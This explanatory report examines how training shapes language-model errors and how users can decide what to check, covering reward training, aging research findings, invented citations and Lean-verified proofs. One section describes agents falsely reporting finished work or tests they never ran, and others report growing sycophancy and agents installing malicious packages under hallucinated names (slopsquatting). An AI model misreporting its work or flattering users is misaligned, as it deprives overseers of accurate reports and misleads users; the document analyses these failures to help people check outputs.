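Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) found much less coherent maps in models trained on taxi journeys in New York. The models learned to give directions from lists of turns, and nearly every turn they proposed was possible. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by those turns, it included streets that don't exist, some running over other streets at impossible angles. Two routes to the same junction should allow the same next turns, but the models often treated them differently. When the researchers forced detours 1% of the time, one model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

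Differences in the training data may explain much of the contrast with Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues used millions of games of random legal moves, which cover a wide range of positions. Vafa and colleagues also found that models formed better maps when trained on random journeys than on sensible ones. Journeys that always follow the best route leave out most side streets. A model seems to learn only as much of a map as it needs to predict its training text, and ordinary text mostly covers familiar situations. A chatbot can therefore give good advice about a typical house purchase but go wrong when one unusual fact, such as a seller who owns only half the house, should change the whole plan.

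### Does reward add abilities or sharpen old ones?

If training on checkable answers only brought out what a base model could already do, the text-predictor picture would survive with a small correction. Researchers have tried to settle this by giving models many attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has this chance of solving it at least once in k attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

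In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that reward-trained models did better than their base models on the first attempt, but the base models caught up or overtook them when given enough attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains how this can happen. Training moves probability toward solutions the base model already produces, and some of its rare solutions disappear.

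| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After training on reward | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The method itself seems to limit what a model can learn. It strengthens successful attempts, so it has nothing to strengthen when the model never solves a problem. If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of success and the model makes 16 attempts, all 16 fail about 98% of the time.

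*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward can nevertheless create abilities, because a model can practise the parts of a hard problem separately. If a base model gets each step of a 40-step proof right half the time, it will complete the whole proof about once in a trillion attempts. If training on easier problems raises its success on each step to 98%, it will complete the proof 45% of the time. In practical terms, the model will have gained a new ability, even though each step was already within its reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* likewise argues that training on easier problems before harder ones can take a model beyond the limit that Yue and colleagues observed.

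The newest work finds a surprisingly small difference between the two kinds of model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) attributes the gain on hard competition problems to a few decisions the base model would not make. It also reviews evidence that base models can already backtrack and check their work, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so. In one of these studies, starting the answer with a short cue ("Alright" for the model Qwen3) recovered much of the improvement.

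Both sides are partly right, and the many-attempts test can't fully decide between them. A base model that gives every token some probability would eventually write any proof, given enough attempts, so its success means little when k, the number of attempts, is astronomically large. The public experiments also use smaller models and shorter training than the leading companies do. For a user who asks once, a rise in the success rate from 2% to 60% is a new ability, whatever researchers call it. That user would be wrong to assume that a task is beyond a model because little text about it exists.

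### How long findings about models last

Many people's ideas about chatbots come from studies of models that companies have since replaced. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, measured how quickly such studies go out of date. They repeated 50 widely cited findings on 20 models from eight developers. The models ranged from small to large and came out between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, Queen and Zou fitted a trend to the size of the effect by release date and compared its level on 30 September 2026 with the original:

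relative effect = fitted effect in September 2026 / effect in the original paper

A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as before, and 0 means it has disappeared. A finding counted as expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained. By this measure, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

The finding that language models often invent citations is among those now out of date. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely made up a reference. Fairly recent models have made mistakes on harder requests, though, such as HalluHard's research questions.

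The table sorts some of the findings by whether someone who thought of models as text predictors would have foreseen them. The sorting is a judgment, and a few findings could go in either column.

| Outcome by September 2026 | Likely text would explain it | Another cause seems more important |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | Invented citations; errors in arithmetic with unusual number bases | Miscounted letters; facts missed in the middle of long inputs; correct answers abandoned when a user objects |
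| Weakened | The reversal curse; failure to combine two facts; made-up software packages; hallucinations in niche subjects; social biases | Judges' preference for longer answers; lapses in following instructions over several turns |
| Strengthened | "Random" numbers that favour some values | Praise that follows the user's preference; judges that favour their own answers |

Most of the errors in the middle column still occur in some form. Rare facts and reversed facts remain a problem because the training text contains so little information about them. The errors that have disappeared were easier to fix. Arithmetic follows rules, and a model can practise it on problems with checkable answers. Kalai and Vempala had already found no statistical reason for models to invent citations.

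Training can easily explain why language models pick random numbers unevenly. When people pick a number from 1 to 10, they choose 7 unusually often, and a base model learns to do the same. Training on approval or reward can then push a model further toward its most common answer, which would explain why the bias has grown. For drawing lots, it is better to have a chatbot run a random-number program than pick the number itself.

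Model judges' bias toward their own answers is harder to classify. A judge might give high marks to text to which it assigns high probability, or it might recognise its own writing. Either way, the bias matters to developers who use models to grade other models.

Six of the 11 claims about sycophancy and deception had expired, including the tendency to drop a correct answer under challenge, but models' praise had come to depend more on what the user liked. In Yang and colleagues' conversations, models likewise almost never gave way on simple facts but usually did on personal choices. More generally, the eight findings that persist mostly concern preferences and judgment, where no program can mark an answer right or wrong.

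The weakness behind an expired finding may remain. Developers can train models against famous failures, so counting the letters in "strawberry" is no longer a fair test of simple counting in general. *Humanity's First Exam* collected new simple questions that leading models failed in 2026. Queen and Zou also note that a claim can expire based on the overall trend while the effect remains strong in individual models.

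Expired effects lasted about 16 months after publication on average, according to Губайловский's news report on the study, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, but the time varied widely. Models stopped reasoning at excessive length about simple sums within about six weeks of the paper that described it. A stereotyped portrayal of Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

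Academic publishing often lags behind AI development. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 published records and found that the models were as little as three weeks old in one study and more than 600 days old in others. In one case, over 15 months passed between the tests and publication. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on Queen and Zou's work, points to an April 2026 journal article that drew conclusions about generative AI as a whole from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The computer scientist Mark Finlayson told Axios (*AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, 2026) that another system can overturn a result a week after the result appears. Readers who see a claim about what chatbots can't do should first look for the model's name and release date.

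### When an agent misreports its own work

Agents have sometimes told users they had finished work they hadn't done, or denied taking steps they had taken. This happens partly because language models produce likely text. People usually write "all tests pass" after running the tests, so that sentence is a likely way for a programming session to end, whether or not the agent ran them.

Reward explains more. Suppose a finished job earns 1 point and an honest "I couldn't finish" earns 0. If the grader catches a false report of success 10% of the time and gives it 0, lying earns 0.9 points on average. With a penalty of L points for a false report that the grader catches, the average is

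0.9 − 0.1L

so honesty pays only if L is greater than 9. Graders who rarely catch false reports need severe penalties to discourage them.

OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting failure, and the model's later results with missing files support this explanation. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, adds a commercial reason. Users notice a refusal and complain, while a made-up analysis looks like a success. He suggests that products should report which files they read, so that users have a record that doesn't depend on the model's own account.

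An agent's statement that it has run a test should be checked, even when the test is routine. Someone who relied only on the text-predictor picture might accept that statement, because they would be looking for mistakes in obscure names and dates.

### Where the errors still follow likely text

The word "text" is now too narrow. In another post that Willison reproduces, Karpathy remarked in 2024 that the "language" in "language model" is a historical accident, because the same method can model image patches, audio or choices of action. Models are also no longer limited to tasks that people have often written about in their training data, so the text-predictor picture has become a poor guide to which problems are too hard for them.

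The text-predictor picture is still a good guide to what a wrong answer will look like when a model works from memory. The wrong answer will usually be the one that most text would lead a reader to expect. In November 2026, N8 Programs asked leading models, without giving them a search tool, how Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think current models should be treated (*Modern LLMs Don’t Know What Yudkowsky and Soares Think of Them*). The two writers are known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Gemini 4 Carbon replied that they see no moral obligation toward current models, and GPT-6 Astra said that Yudkowsky generally doesn't regard the models as beings whose welfare matters. Only Claude Fable 5.2 gave a clearly different answer, saying that both men treat the question as serious.

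Most text about Yudkowsky and Soares concerns the danger from AI, so a reader who knew only that might well guess that they don't care about AI welfare. Even GPT-6 Astra, which solves research-level mathematics problems, seems to have produced much the same guess.

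## Which tasks need checking, and how much?

Knowing how a model learned helps a user predict its errors. To decide what to check, the user also has to consider what an error would cost and how much work it would take to find. A check is worthwhile if, on average, it prevents more loss than it costs:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance of an error, d is the chance that the check catches it, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the cost of the check, including the user's time.

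The rule comes from comparing two averages. Without a check, the average loss is pL. With one, it is c for the check plus p(1 − d)L for the errors the check misses. Checking therefore reduces the average loss by pdL − c. This assumes that an error takes almost no time or money to correct once found. If it takes more, the user should subtract that amount from L.

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks a chatbot for the last day she can cancel a supplier's contract. Missing it would cost the firm $5,000. If such answers are wrong 2% of the time and reading the cancellation clause herself would catch 90% of the errors, the check saves 0.02 × 0.9 × $5,000 = $90 on average. It takes about $20 worth of her time, so she should do it.

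She then asks for a title for the firm's newsletter. There may be a 30% chance that the title she picks is dull, but a dull title costs the firm perhaps $10 in lost interest. Asking a colleague who notices half of all dull titles would save the firm 0.3 × 0.5 × $10 = $1.50 on average but use $5 of his time, so she should use the title without asking him.

Users rarely know p, but they can work out how large it must be for checking to be worth the cost. For the contract, p must be above c/(dL), which is 20/(0.9 × 5,000), or 0.44%. The owner doesn't need to know whether the chatbot is wrong 1% or 5% of the time, because she should check in either case.

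The same arithmetic helps decide how thorough a check should be. Searching the contract for the word "cancel" might cost $2 and catch 60% of errors. The table shows the average saving from each check minus its cost, with p still at 2%.

| Loss if the error gets through | Quick search | Reading the clause |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | −$0.80 | −$18.20 |
| $1,000 | $10 | −$2 |
| $5,000 | $58 | $70 |

### Checking a long list

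If each of 200 references independently has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Whether that matters depends on what the list is for. In a court filing, one false reference might cost a lawyer $5,000 in penalties and lost business, and a second might add little. The average loss without checks is then about $4,330. Checks that catch 90% of the false references cut the chance of at least one getting through to 18%, and the average loss to about $900. At $2 per reference, checking the whole list costs $400. If the list is only for the lawyer's own reading, she can wait to find out whether an article exists until she wants to read it.

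Spot checks are useful for estimating an error rate, but they leave errors outside the sample uncorrected. If two of 200 references are false, a random sample of 20 will miss both about 81% of the time.

### Outputs that are cheaper to check than to produce

In Simian Words' *The generation vs verification delta explains why LLM's are useful*, a blogger describes asking ChatGPT for a word that was on the tip of their tongue. It suggested "confers", and the blogger recognized it at once. The check took no effort and could hardly fail, because the blogger already knew the word. If a model supplies the name of a village postmaster, the name can look just as right, but a user who has never heard it can't check it from memory.

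The AI researcher Jason Wei examined this difference between producing and checking in a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

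Many answers in mathematics are hard to find but easy to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of differential equations. A student who can't solve y″ − 2y′ + y = 2eˣ can still differentiate a chatbot's answer, x²eˣ, twice and confirm that it satisfies the equation. The paper concludes that an unreliable model is acceptable when checking is far easier than solving, since the student can throw away wrong answers and ask again.

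This also works at the research level. The newsletter *Verification Is the Real Capability* (July 2026) described a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, that Claude Fable had helped to find. The conjecture implies that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, the map never gives the same output for two different inputs. The counterexample fits in a tweet, and a reader can check it by calculating the determinant and confirming that the given inputs produce the same output.

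Preparation can make checking faster. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a set of test cases for a program. Both take work to prepare, but each new answer then takes only seconds to mark.

Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train a model to do it. Karpathy made a similar argument in a 2025 essay on verifiability. He expected faster progress on mathematics and code than on creative work, strategic work, or work that depends on context and common sense.

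Errors tend to be rarest in work where they are easiest to find, and more common in advice and judgment, where checking is slow or impossible. There are exceptions, because a check that is easy for the developer may not be easy for the user. For example, a company that trains a model on competition problems has the answers, but a student who brings the model a new problem has no answer to check against.

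### Eleven common tasks

The ratings in this table are judgments about typical requests to a leading chatbot in late 2026, and a particular request can differ a good deal from the typical one.

| Task | Likely error | Ease of checking | Cost of an error | Check to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | Dull or unoriginal ideas, often | Easy | Very low | Choose by taste; search before calling an idea new |
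| Rewording | A lost condition or changed emphasis, seldom | Easy with the original alongside | Usually low | Compare names, numbers and conditions |
| Summarising a supplied text | Omissions and unsupported additions, sometimes | Additions easy, omissions harder | Depends on who relies on it | Trace the main claims to the text, then skim it for what is missing |
| Translation | Wrong sense or tone; more often in rare languages | Hard without both languages | Low for a menu, high for a consent form | Ask someone who reads both languages |
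| Common facts | Outdated answers, seldom | Easy | Usually low | None, unless the fact may have changed |
| Obscure facts | Invented details, often without search | Moderate | Varies | Find a source outside the chatbot |
| Citations and quotations | A real source that doesn't support the claim | Existence easy, support slower | High in court or in print | Open the source and read the passage |
| Calculations | Wrong formula or data, more often than wrong arithmetic | Fairly easy | High for money or doses | Estimate the result; try a case with a known answer |
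| Code | Mishandled unusual cases | Easy with good tests | Low for a one-off script, high for payments | Run tests, look up packages, review security |
| Legal or medical advice | A rule that doesn't fit the person's case | Hard for a non-expert | High | Read the official guidance; ask a professional before acting |
| Irreversible actions by an agent | A wrong target or a misread instruction | Easy before, useless after | High | Approve each action in advance; keep backups |

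Translation is hard to classify because the difficulty of checking it depends on the reader. Someone who speaks both languages can check a letter in a minute or two. Someone who speaks only one often has the model translate the letter back, which catches missing sentences and wrong numbers but can hide a wrong word. If an English letter invites customers to visit the bank and the French version says "rive", the bank of a river, the model may well translate it back as "bank". For languages with little written text, there may also be few people to ask. Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification* reports that Wei contrasted AI's success at competition mathematics with its trouble translating Tlingit, an indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada. Wei attributes this trouble to rare translations being hard to verify, though the shortage of Tlingit text for pretraining probably matters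 at least as much.

For agents, which act as well as write, reducing L is often easier than improving the check. An agent that deletes the wrong folder does little harm if the company made a backup an hour earlier. An email to 5,000 customers can't be unsent, so a person should read it before the agent sends it.

### Code and what tests miss

A test runs a piece of code on an input and compares the result with the correct one. If a shop charges £4.95 to ship orders under £50 and ships the rest for free, one test might check that shipping is £4.95 for a £40 order, and another that it is free for a £60 order. A computer can run a thousand such tests in a few seconds.

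Tests work best when people write them before the model changes the code. Willison describes how Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, had a coding agent look for ways to speed up Liquid, the company's software for building web pages from templates. The agent ran about 120 experiments, and the final version was 53% faster on Shopify's benchmarks. Liquid already had 974 tests, so the agent could check after each experiment whether it had broken anything. Willison thinks this kind of work would have been impossible without them.

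A program can pass every test and still be wrong. If the model had written the shop's rule as "more than £50", the tests at £40 and £60 would both pass, but a customer who spent exactly £50 would pay for shipping. A third test, at £50, would reveal the mistake. But if the model also writes that test, it may repeat the mistake and set the expected charge at £4.95, so the test would pass. The shop's owner can avoid this by choosing a few test cases and writing down the right answers before looking at the code.

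Some tests don't need a known answer. If a program sorts a mailing list, a tester can generate a thousand random lists and check that each comes out in alphabetical order with the same names it had before. This catches mistakes in cases nobody thought to write down, such as two customers with the same surname.

Security is harder to test because the tester has to imagine what an attacker would do. A web shop may show customers their own orders but also show them a stranger's if they change one digit in the page's address. A test that only checks whether customers can see their own orders won't detect this. Wei says that a layperson could quickly check whether a site like Instagram works. They could see whether it displays photographs, but not whether it stores passwords safely. For code that handles money or personal data, an experienced programmer should read the relevant parts as well as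 run the tests.

### Packages that don't exist

Programmers usually rely on packages, which are pieces of software that other people publish on public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a language model writes code, it sometimes names packages to install that don't exist. A name that joins two familiar words in the usual style is a likely prediction whether or not a package has that name.

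Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models for *We Have a Package for You!* (2024). On average, 5.2% of the package names from commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7% from openly available models. The models produced 205,474 different invented names.

Most invented package names do little harm, because the installation fails and the programmer sees an error message. But criminals can work out which names models tend to invent and publish malicious software under them, which the programmer then installs. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

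The problem remains in newer models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned didn't exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The one openly available model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer much worse than the others. All five models invented 104 names in common, so a criminal could reach users of several chatbots by publishing one package under one of those names. The current rate for a leading coding agent may be lower, because Churilov ran the Claude models without extended reasoning and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with very little, and companies have since released stronger models.

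Criminals don't seem to have taken much advantage of this yet. About 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, and publishing a list of the names did not noticeably speed up registration. However, at least 23 of the names that the models suggested had hosted malicious software that the registries later removed.

The decision rule is useful for a risk this small. A rough estimate is that 4% of package names are invented, 1% of the invented names have since been registered, and 10% of those registered are malicious, though the last figure is a guess. The chance that a given name is dangerous is therefore one in 25,000. If an infection would cost a company $100,000, the average loss is $4 per package. A lookup that catches 80% of the dangerous names saves an average of $3.20 per package and takes about a minute, or perhaps $1 of a programmer's time.

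The lookup has to confirm that the package is the right one, not just that it exists. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) describes a programmer who wants to extract tables from PDF files and whose chatbot suggests the package "tabula". PyPI has a package with that name, but it formats text tables, has nothing to do with PDFs and was last updated in 2012. The right one is "tabula-py". Spracklen told Communications of the ACM that checking names against a master list isn't enough either, because a malicious package is on the list as soon as a criminal publishes it. It is safer to copy the package name from the website of the tool the programmer wants.

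When an agent installs packages by itself, nobody checks their names first. In July 2026, Kovacs reported in *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* that researchers had used names invented by AI to run their own code through popular AI assistants. The next month, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported that agents had installed such code inside company networks. A company can limit the agent to approved packages, or run it on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or customer records.

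### How a computer checked the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematical proofs can be given the strictest automatic checks. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 is 17 million lines long, and nobody has read it all. Mathematicians are still sure it is correct, because he wrote it with Claude in Lean, a programming language in which proofs can be checked automatically.

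In Lean, an author writes both the statement of a theorem and its proof as exact code. Every step of the proof has to follow from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems by fixed rules. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author might write the numbers as 2m and 2n and their sum as 2(m + n). Lean accepts this sum because it follows from the rules of arithmetic, but would reject 2(m + n) + 1 as the sum. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that a small program called the kernel does the final check of every proof, so users need to trust only the kernel, not whoever wrote the proof. A language model can write a proof millions of lines long, and the kernel will reject it if any step is invalid.

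A new proof can use the nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in the public library Mathlib, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one the author had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The post gives two lines of Lean that appear to state the theorem for all natural numbers. But in Lean 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

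People would notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If an author accidentally requires n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no number qualifies, so the theorem is trivially true and Lean will accept a very short proof of it.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement takes only a few lines. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces it, and in ordinary notation it reads:

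if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½

where ζ is the Riemann zeta function and s is any complex number. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, whereas Lean gives every function some value everywhere. A number theorist can compare this with the textbook version in a few minutes. Its definitions come from Mathlib, and people had written them before the proof existed. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll described that work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).

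The Lean and Mathlib communities based their certification on four checks. Experts had vetted the statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. One took three minutes and 15 seconds on a powerful computer, according to Sutherland, and another took about 28 minutes.

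The extra checkers guard against faults in the kernel. Breitner says people found a number of such faults in 2026, partly because AI had become good at finding them. The faster of the two checkers, Breitner's con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the checked proof could be wrong only if all of the checking programs were at fault.

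Other results need more human checking. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 came with Lean code, but Xena counted around 38 whose code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these is about Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, and its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily have assumed it did.

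Some statements are also very long. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them not in Mathlib. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

Lean now takes much less work to use. Hales says that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's models produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can check their own papers.

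A successful check shows that a theorem is true but reveals little about why. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the proof by computer and then began writing a guide for human readers with the help of models from three companies. By 22 November the draft was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 assumptions that were proved only in the Lean code. Mathematicians will therefore be able to use the hypothesis before they have a full explanation of why it is true.

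### Judging research proposals

Nobody can state in Lean that a research proposal is worth funding. Suppose a charity can pay for one of 40 proposals and asks a chatbot to rank them. The only direct test of the ranking would be to fund all 40 and compare the results several years later. The charity will learn only how the one it funds turns out, and even if that project succeeds, it can't tell whether another would have done better.

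*LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) sets aside tasks such as judging a poem, because people have no objective standard for them. Judging a research proposal is partly like this, since people disagree about which questions are important. But whether an experiment will work is a matter of fact, although it takes a long time to find out.

The usual check is a second opinion from an expert reviewer, who will catch some bad recommendations. But reviewers disagree with one another, and a reviewer who sees the chatbot's ranking first may be influenced by it, so d is modest and hard to estimate. The charity should ask the reviewer to rank the proposals before seeing the chatbot's list.

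Some parts of the job are quick to check. A search can show whether someone has already done the study, and a spreadsheet can show whether the budget adds up. If a proposal aims to detect a rise in recovery from 50% to 60% with 50 patients in each group, a standard formula shows that it needs nearly 400 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that rise. If a chatbot points out a problem like this, the charity can confirm it in minutes, which makes the comment more useful than a score out of ten.

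An expensive check can still be worthwhile when the stakes are high. If the top-ranked project costs $50,000 and has a 40% chance of being a waste, a $5,000 pilot study that detects half of the wasteful projects saves 0.4 × 0.5 × $50,000 = $10,000 on average. For a $10,000 project, the same pilot would save only $2,000, which is less than it costs, so the charity would do better to skip it.

Charities may prefer to use the chatbot only to decide which proposals to read first. A bad ranking then does less harm, but only if someone eventually reads the proposals near the bottom. If nobody does, the charity could miss a good proposal that the model ranked 38th and never find out. Reading a few randomly chosen low-ranked proposals would at least show whether this is happening.

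### Does checking cancel the time saved?

A common objection is that a chatbot is useless if its users have to check everything. The blogger at Simian Words calls this a lazy argument, on the grounds that recognising a good answer takes less effort than producing one. That is true of a forgotten word but not of everything people ask for. A chatbot saves time if

g + v + fT < T

where T is the time the user would need to do the task alone, g is the time spent asking, v is the time spent checking, and f is the chance that the user ends up doing the task anyway.

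A letter of complaint might take an hour to write. If asking a chatbot for a draft takes 3 minutes, checking it takes 7, and one draft in ten is unusable and the user has to write the letter after all, the average is 3 + 7 + 6 = 16 minutes. The user already knows what happened, so they can quickly see whether the letter describes it correctly. Not all of the 7 minutes is extra work, because users also have to reread letters they write themselves.

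The objection is correct for a single obscure date. If finding a reliable source takes five minutes, it still takes five minutes after a chatbot has suggested an answer, unless the suggestion makes the source easier to find.

Checking a long factual text can take longer than writing one. An essay with 40 factual claims might take someone three hours to research and write. At five minutes per claim, the pace of HalluHard's annotators, checking a chatbot's version would take three hours and 20 minutes. The user could check only the eight claims that the argument depends on, which would take 40 minutes. If each of the remaining 32 has a 2% chance of being wrong, there is a 48% chance that at least one is wrong. That risk may be acceptable in notes for a discussion group, but it is too high for a newspaper.

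Users can also ask for output that is quicker to check, such as a summary that gives a page number for every claim or a budget that shows its intermediate totals. *What's Software 3.0?*, a summary of a talk by Karpathy, argues that people get more out of a model's work the faster they can verify it.

Setting up a check takes time too, and it saves time overall only if the task comes up often enough. A bookkeeper might spend two hours on a spreadsheet that compares the totals a chatbot reads from invoices with the payments on the bank statement. If the spreadsheet saves one minute per invoice, it makes up for those two hours after 120 invoices. A firm that handles 300 invoices a month would reach that number in less than two weeks, but one that handles five a month would take two years.

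## Do people who understand the training check better?

Anyone can usually find out in a minute whether a cited paper or court case exists, so when an invented one turns up in a published document, probably nobody checked. Counts of such references give a rough idea of how well people check, but they don't measure what those people knew about how models are trained.

### Invented references in research papers

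*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three sites where researchers post work before journals review it, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. A program looked up each reference's title in two large databases, then searched Google Scholar for the ones it couldn't find.

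Some real references fail such a search because of typing errors or because no database lists them, so Zhao and colleagues didn't label any single reference as invented. They measured how often the search failed before chatbots became common and attributed the increase since then to language models. The table gives their estimates for August 2025, the last month in the data.

| Collection | Invented, as a share of all references | Estimated number that month |
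|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mathematics, physics, computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to December, these collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The true number is probably higher, because the program searched only for titles that don't exist.

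On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references failed the search rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which half or more failed rose by only 0.1 points. A few papers full of fake references therefore don't explain the increase. The pattern fits authors who accept a chatbot's suggestions and check only some of them.

Researchers who cited invented work tended to be less experienced. On arXiv papers with invented references, the last-named author, often the senior one, had published 62% fewer earlier papers than the last-named author on similar papers without them. Someone who knows a field well may notice that a supposedly important article is unfamiliar, even if they know little about language models.

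Other readers rarely caught what the authors had missed. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of invented references get past arXiv's moderators, whose job doesn't include auditing reference lists. When bioRxiv papers with invented references later appeared in journals, 85% of those references remained. Some fakes now appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them, so a careful reader has to open the work itself.

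### Why the fakes increased as models improved

Queen and Zou found that two leading models of 2026 rarely invented references, which seems hard to reconcile with the audit. Timing partly explains the difference, because the audit ends in August 2025 and authors may have collected their references months before they posted a paper, perhaps with a free or outdated model. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented between 20% and 91% of the references they supplied.

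People also ask for references more often. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 citations from ten commercial models and found that no model offered any unless the prompt called for them. The number of fakes that reach print is roughly

n × s × h × m

where n is the number of references in new papers, s is the share that authors took from a chatbot, h is the share of those that the chatbot invented, and m is the share of the inventions that nobody catches.

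Suppose that papers contain a million references, that authors get 2% of them from chatbots, that 20% of those are invented, and that half of the invented ones go uncaught. The papers will contain 2,000 fake references. If models become ten times as accurate but authors use them for ten times as many references, the number is still 2,000. The audit can't separate these factors, so its rising totals don't prove that people check less than they used to.

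### Invented cases in court

In 2023 a New York judge penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The story was reported around the world, and Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls hoping that the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed 116 cases in May 2025 and 712 by the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By May 2026 it listed 1,398. The total reached 2,334 that November, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

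The flow of new cases may be slowing. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. He mostly credits better models and tools. The four counts total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database held only 712 at the end of 2025. If he sorts cases by decision date, he must have found more than 200 of the older cases after 2025, and the recent quarters will also grow as he finds more cases. Some of the decline may therefore disappear.

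Lawyers' use of AI has meanwhile gone up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the decline is real, the risk per user has fallen faster than the totals have.

Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves and may have neither legal training nor a subscription to a legal database. But some involve professionals. For one Georgia case, Charlotin's database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as AI users. The state's supreme court barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and threw out the trial court's order. Courts handle millions of cases a year, though, and Charlotin doesn't think the total is large.

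### Knowing that models err, knowing where, and taking the time

A user can miss an error because they don't know that models make errors, because they suspect the wrong parts of an answer, or because they don't take the time to look. Suppose a chatbot's report contains 20 claims, two of them false, and the user has time to check four.

| What the user knows | What they check | Errors found, on average |
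|---|---|---|
| Nothing about errors | Nothing | 0 of 2 |
| Models make errors | Four claims at random | 0.4 of 2 |
| The errors are among the five exact figures | Four of the five figures | 1.6 of 2 |

A user who knows where to look finds four times as many errors with the same effort. If a deadline leaves no time for checks, the user finds no errors in any of the three cases.

Understanding how a language model is trained should mostly help people choose what to check, but it doesn't give them more time to check before a deadline. For example, it gives them reason to suspect an obscure date more than the name of a capital city, and a recently changed fee more than one that has stayed the same for years.

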